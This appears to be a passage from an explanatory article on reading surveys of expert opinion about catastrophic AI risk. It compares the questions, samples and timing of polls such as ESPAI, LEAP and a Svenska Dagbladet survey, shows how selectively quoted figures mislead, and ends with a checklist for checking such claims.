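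Bloomberg found the table both reassuring and alarming. Superforecasters were less worried than the AI experts, but even they gave a 0.1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so that chance is equivalent to an average loss of more than 800,000 lives. When the institute asked both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their estimates roughly doubled. This result is more useful to a government than the headline figures because it suggests that the forecasters think slower progress would reduce the risk.

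The institute has since launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts made by language models. Harford reports that their forecast chance of AI killing about a billion people is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. A hurried reader could easily mistake "AI forecasters" for people who make forecasts about AI. The models may be good forecasters, but they were probably trained on published estimates, including those in these surveys, so a match with the experts' forecasts would not be independent confirmation. Harford thinks the dashboard's questions about smaller disasters are useful because we can observe those disasters and perhaps learn something about larger ones.

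NDTV also reported an estimate for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that, within five years and without further safeguards, AI would cause more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Either outcome is enough, so a very expensive cyberattack could count even if nobody died. Hurricane Katrina, for comparison, did over $100 billion of damage. Someone who remembers only "experts, 10%, five years" might confuse this with Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies. Specifying no further safeguards improves the question, because experts who expect new rules can't give a lower estimate on that basis.

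The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October also asked about risks. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. The most common choices for the main danger of the next ten years were malicious use (37.9%) and economic and political effects such as the concentration of power (28.2%). Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

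Alliancy also reported that more than half of the researchers wanted a slowdown or a pause. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. With only 103 respondents, the poll has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, so it can't establish that this was a majority view. The 55% total also can't be compared directly with the 35% who preferred slower progress in ESPAI 2023, because the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. Support for a slowdown may well have risen after the summer's incidents, but the 20-point difference is not a reliable measure of any increase.

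The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the survey asked about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%. If those three averaged 70% and 47 others all answered zero, the mean would still be 4.2%. Omni sensibly describes the range of opinion and gives no average. It also reports that some respondents thought too little was known to give any estimate, a view that ESPAI's percentages can't show.

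### Who was asked?

The polls differ as much in their respondents as in their questions.

| Survey | Respondents | How the organisers chose them | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Invited authors at six publication venues | Extinction or similar disempowerment, mostly with no deadline |
| LEAP 2026 | About 340 experts and 60 superforecasters | Recruited a standing panel by expertise or forecasting record | Death of at least 10% of humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
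| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over 270 international experts | Not stated by NDTV | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards |
| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers | Not stated by Alliancy | AI-caused catastrophe this century |
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Not stated by Omni | Extinction or similar loss of control before 2050 |

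Of the five, only ESPAI has a population that an outsider could reconstruct, by looking up who published at the six venues. Someone who has only the press accounts of the last three can't tell whether the organisers wrote to a random sample, asked people they knew or published an open invitation. An editor who wants a lively article may look for people with strong opinions, which would overrepresent both extremes. Unless the organisers explain how they found the participants, these polls can show that some researchers hold a view, but not how common it is.

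ESPAI had a better sample than a newspaper survey of 50 people, but its results came out 21 months after the survey, while a newspaper can ask about last week's news. Readers in October 2026 therefore had good evidence about opinion in December 2024 but only weak evidence about current opinion.

### True numbers, chosen carefully

A campaigner does not need to misquote a survey to give a one-sided impression. All the figures in this table come from the page on which AI Impacts published the results of ESPAI 2022:

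| Someone who wants to slow AI down could quote | Someone who opposes this could quote |
|---|---|
| 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 25% gave it no chance at all |
| The average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% | The average chance of a good or extremely good outcome was 50% |
| 58% called the problem described by Stuart Russell very important or among the most important in the field | 40% thought it less valuable to work on today than other problems, and 27% thought it more valuable |
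| 33% thought an argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely to be correct | 46% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely |

Someone who read only one column would get a very different idea of the field from someone who read only the other. Opponents of a slowdown could also cite the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. This result is rarely quoted, although the question was similar to ESPAI's, which has produced a median of 5% three times.

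Harford suggests asking what a forecast is for, since people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or improve their reputations as well as to help with decisions. The same question is useful for survey results. If a writer would reach the same conclusion whether the number were 2% or 20%, the number is there for effect, and readers can judge the argument without it.

### How to check a claim

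Most of the mistakes above are easy to find with the original survey open. These checks take a few minutes:

1. **Read the exact question.** Look for the event, the deadline and anything that respondents had to assume. "Or" is worth particular attention, as in "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".
2. **Find out how many people answered that question and how the organisers found them.** The total for the whole survey may be several times larger. If an article doesn't explain how the organisers chose people, don't read its percentages as shares of the field.
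3. **Work out what the percentage counts.** It may be a share of researchers or a probability they gave, and if it is a probability, it may be a median or a mean.
4. **Look for the dates when people answered.** The publication date can be almost two years later.
5. **Read the results next to the one quoted.** Another version of the question may have given a different answer.

In 2026, people again claimed that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, this time citing the 2024 survey. A more precise version would read: "In December 2024, 51% of the 1,489 AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." A careful writer would add that about one in ten of the people invited replied to the survey.
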